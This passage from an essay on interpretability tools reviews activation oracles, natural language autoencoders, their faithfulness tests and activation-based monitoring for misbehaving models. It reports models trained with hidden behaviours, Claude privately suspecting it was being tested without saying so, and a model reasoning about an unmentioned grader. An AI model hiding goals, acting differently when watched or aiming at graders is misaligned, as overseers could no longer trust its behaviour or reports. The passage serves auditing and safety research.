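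The hidden behaviours may also be unusually easy to read from activations because the researchers trained each one into a model directly and narrowly, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Their main results use only one base model. Most models in late 2026 are much more capable than Haiku 4.5, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence.

### Turning activations into sentences

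Other comparisons have been more favorable to tools that use model internals. Anthropic reports that activation oracles did best on three of four auditing tasks, although they had not been trained on activations from the altered models.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One, $V$, describes an activation $h$ in words, and the other, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The training minimises

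$$\big\lVert h-R(V(h))\big\rVert^2$$

This expression doesn't require the description to be true. The two models could in principle develop a code in which "the user is angry" stands for a question about France, and still reconstruct activations perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, but they found that descriptions became more informative as training went on. They also checked their main findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

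On an automated auditing benchmark, agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed the alternatives, even without access to the target model's training data. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the baselines, so most audits still failed.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies such tools to the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. One test used models that narrow fine-tuning had caused to misbehave more broadly. Natural language autoencoders scored well above an agent that could only chat with the model, and slightly below activation oracles on average. ADL, a simpler method that needs no training, did better than both the autoencoders and the oracles. Comparing activations requires the earlier version of the model,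 which a developer usually has but an outside auditor may not. The significance of beating a chat-only agent also depends on that agent's prompts, since in *AuditBench* generated prompts alone raised success from about 35% to as much as 58%.

A more basic worry is that a tool may describe the text rather than the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion and tests for it with models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three models with different secret words receive the same user message. A tool that only rewrote the message could not distinguish the models, so naming each model's word correctly would require information from the activations.

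The same worry applies to the best-known finding from these tools. Anthropic found descriptions suggesting that Claude thought it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, although Claude never said so in those runs. The share was below 1% in real conversations, so the tool doesn't report suspicion everywhere. But test problems also look different from real conversations, so a tool that only rewrote the text might show a difference too.

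*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes tests in which researchers know more about what the description should contain. One tests whether a description can distinguish errors caused by a misleading hint from other errors, and another tests whether it reveals that the model has represented its own answer as made up. These tests matter because developers already rely on such descriptions. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

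### Monitoring and investigations

Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). One priority is monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

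Lindsey's reasons have little to do with input attributions. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. People who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more. Investigators also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved, and a ranking of the words in its prompt may not reveal that.

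A monitor can be worth running even when it is too unreliable to use alone. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain serious misbehaviour, and a monitor flags 60 of those and 1% of the rest. It misses 40 cases and raises about 10,000 false alarms. But if reading the outputs catches 70 of the 100, and the two methods miss cases independently, together they catch 88. Further checks can then separate the real cases from the false alarms. A guided search similarly tests its candidates on the model.
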